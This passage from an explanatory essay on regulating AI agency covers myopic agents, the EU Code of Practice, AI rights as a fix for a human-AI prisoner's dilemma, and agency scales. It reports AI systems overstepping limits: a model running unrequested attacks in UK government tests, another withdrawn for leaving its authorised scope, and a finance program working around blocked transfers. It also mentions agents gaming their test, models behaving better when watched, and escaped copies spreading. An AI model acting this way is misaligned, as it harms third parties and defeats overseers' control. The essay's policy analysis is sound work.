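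Cohen has suggested limiting a system's goal instead of removing it. In his design, an agent works with one person in a sealed room and receives reward only until that person presses the button to leave. The agent may understand that its advice will change the world outside, but it receives no reward after the button is pressed, so it has nothing to gain from planning further ahead. He concedes that this would be inconvenient for a business that wants its agents to deal with customers constantly. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) writes that the known solutions, including short-sighted agents and imitation of humans, "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability". If he is right, a company that adopts them voluntarily will lose business to one that doesn't. He concludes that countries will need to coordinate.

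### Agency as one hazardous property among many

The European Union takes a less drastic approach to goals. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a 2025 Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Companies may choose other methods, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on these models in August 2026 (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

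The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, lists possible sources of risk under three headings. The last column of the table applies them to the finance program, which is far too small for the Code to cover.

| Source of risk | Meaning | Examples in the Code | In the finance program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What a model can do | Hacking, long-range planning, evading human oversight | It can work out how to split a transfer |
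| Propensities | What a model tends to do | Disregard for the law, "power-seeking", colluding with other AI systems | It tends to work around a limit instead of stopping |
| Affordances | What its situation allows it to do | Access to tools, level of human oversight, number of users | It has access to her account and nobody has to approve its transfers |

All three lists include aspects of agency. Planning and working autonomously are capabilities, "goal-pursuing" is a propensity, and how much autonomy people allow a model is an affordance. A company can reduce the danger by changing any of the three. The finance program's seller could do it most cheaply by requiring the customer to approve every transfer, which would not change the model's capabilities or propensities.

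According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks. Three also appear in hazard-based proposals: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code also lists AI models, along with spies and disgruntled employees, among the insiders who might attack a developer's security. Both provisions deal with systems that might act against their developers, without requiring anyone to decide whether those systems have minds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* credits the Code with making companies look at more sources of risk than before.

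The main weakness is that the lists don't specify how much of a propensity is too much, and developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code also calls for developers to draw out both a model's capabilities and its propensities, but pushing the model harder doesn't make both measurements more accurate. Pushing helps testers find out what the model can do. If they push until it disobeys, though, they may learn little about what it does without that pressure.

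### Giving AI systems something to lose

Governments usually deal with people who have conflicting goals by giving them reasons to cooperate, rather than by banning or redesigning them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to do the same for future AI systems that can make and carry out their own long-term plans. They expect such systems to have goals that people don't share. Using game theory, they argue that people and AI systems would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

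The numbers in the table are made up for illustration. In each cell, the first number is what humans get and the second is what the AI system gets.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1, although they would each get 3 if neither attacked.

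*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes to change these numbers by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then trade. If trade were worth an extra 2 to each side, peace would give each side 5, while attacking a peaceful partner would still give the attacker only 4. In this argument, merely protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law does for some animals, would have little effect because it would give them nothing to trade. Salib and Goldstein compare this to how trade discourages war between countries, and they base the rights on human safety instead of AI welfare.

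Trade would not remove the danger altogether. In the example, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0, so peace lasts only while each side trusts the other. The gains from trade also have to be large. If trade added only 0.5, each side would get 3.5 from peace, and both would be back in the original dilemma. The gains could be that small if AI systems learned to do, at lower cost, everything people do, leaving people with little to sell.

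The proposal also requires an AI system that lasts long enough to benefit from trade and pursues something that money can buy. An agent in the July incident ran for hours or days and was trying to pass a test. A bank account would have given it little reason to stop, and might have helped it rent more computers. Utah, which forbids its government bodies to recognise AI personhood, would presumably have to change its law first. The proposal conflicts more deeply with Cohen's, which would forbid companies to build the systems that Salib and Goldstein want to bargain with. Their plan makes most sense as a fallback if such a ban fails.

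### Whether the law can measure agency

A ban, a propensity test and a safety limit on agents all need some way to measure agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, a system that can act only as its operator dictates, to A.5, a system that does everything without oversight. They add three more scales, for how much a system can affect its surroundings (efficacy), how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can do. They then grade four systems:

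| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles show why a single number for agency would mislead a regulator. AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this scale, but it can only affect a game of Go. The car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy, and regulators can regulate it as a car. The grades are judgements, so two experts might reasonably disagree about whether a system belongs at 3 or 4. Nobody can meaningfully add the scores together either.

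A profile describes a system in use, and the same model can have several profiles. If a company gives a model new tools, a longer memory or control of machinery, the model's profile changes even though its weights stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. This approach would fit a law that regulates uses better than one that licenses models.

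*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) proposes that regulators look at how far agents operate on their own. The paper points out that future agents may keep learning while they work. One part of an agent might slowly work out how to do a task, and then a faster part is retrained to do it without planning. A regulator who counts the FLOP in a training run would then struggle to tell when the run had ended.

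Measures of goal-directedness instead compare how well a program's behaviour can be predicted with and without assuming it has a goal. Suppose testers block the finance program's transfer 100 times. A program that only follows a script should stop or report an error each time, while one that is trying to complete the transfer should look for another route. If the program finds another route 90 times, assuming a goal predicts its behaviour much better. The test cannot identify the goal, since the program might be trying to earn interest or just to finish its task. A safety regulator may not need to know which, because the danger is that the program keeps going after somebody has blocked it.

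Tests of agents more often measure how many tasks they complete, which does not separate persistence from skill. A September 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute has this problem. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on a target outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

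The newer model could complete more than four times as many attacks because it is more skilled, even if it is no more inclined to attack. If both models tried in 40 percent of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in about 16 percent, they would produce these results. Either explanation should worry someone deciding whether to release Astra, because a completed attack does the same damage. But someone trying to fix the model needs to know how often it tried.

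OpenAI has since acted on a measure of this kind. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is one of the clearest cases of a company holding back a model because of its tendencies rather than its capabilities.

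Authorised scope may be the most practical version of agency for a law to use. Testers can compare a list of what a model was allowed to do with a record of what it did, without a theory of its goals. The law would have to require a reasonably specific scope, since an agent that a company permits to do "anything necessary" can never exceed its permission. It would also have to define "reliably". Even a model that leaves its scope only once in 1,000 tasks would do so about 1,000 times a day if customers gave it a million daily tasks. How serious these breaches are depends on whether the model opens the wrong file or breaks into another company.

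### Pathogens as a better comparison than explosives

Explosives law gives little guidance on a hazard that multiplies and changes. Pathogens do both without having a mind or goals, and governments regulate them by their effects. A laboratory inspector needs to know how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists.

American law on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins already accounts for copying. It exempts small amounts of certain toxins from its main requirements, but not small amounts of listed live viruses, because a few virus particles can become billions. Model weights can also be copied, so this approach fits them much better than a table of distances based on pounds of explosive. The law also requires prior approval for some experiments, such as ones that could make a listed organism resistant to important medicines. An AI equivalent would require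 permission to train a model in ways that might give it a dangerous new ability, even if the model was harmless beforehand.

A regulator can also measure an AI's spread without referring to its goals. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose 100 copies of an AI model escape, and each sets up an average of 1.2 new copies before defenders remove it. The tenth round of copying would produce about 620 copies. If faster detection cut the average to 0.9, the tenth round would produce only about 35, and the outbreak would die out. A regulator could therefore aim to keep the number below 1. Such spread does not require an advanced mind. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) notes that computer worms have long copied themselves and avoided detection. A large model is easier to contain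 than a worm in one way, because every copy needs expensive chips.

Supporters of strict AI rules often mention gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. Bengio and colleagues cite it as a case where governments have applied the precautionary principle, which calls for special care when a risk is severe and nobody knows how likely it is. Cohen uses it to answer academics who want to study openly released models. In his interview with Kraus, he compared publishing a dangerous model to releasing a pathogen "into the wild so that people can study" it. He was discussing only models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe, and for those he has a good point, because researchers could study them in a secure laboratory. The comparison would be unfair to most open models, which have spread widely without causing comparable damage.

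The comparison fails because a virus cannot study its safeguards and plan around them, as the agents did with their test in July. A virus also doesn't behave better when a scientist is watching, so a careful laboratory experiment can reveal a good deal about how it will behave elsewhere. Even a well-run test of a capable AI model may not reveal this. Rules modelled on biosafety would have to require continued checks on a model's behaviour after release, and give somebody the power to withdraw it quickly if it starts doing things it never did in testing.
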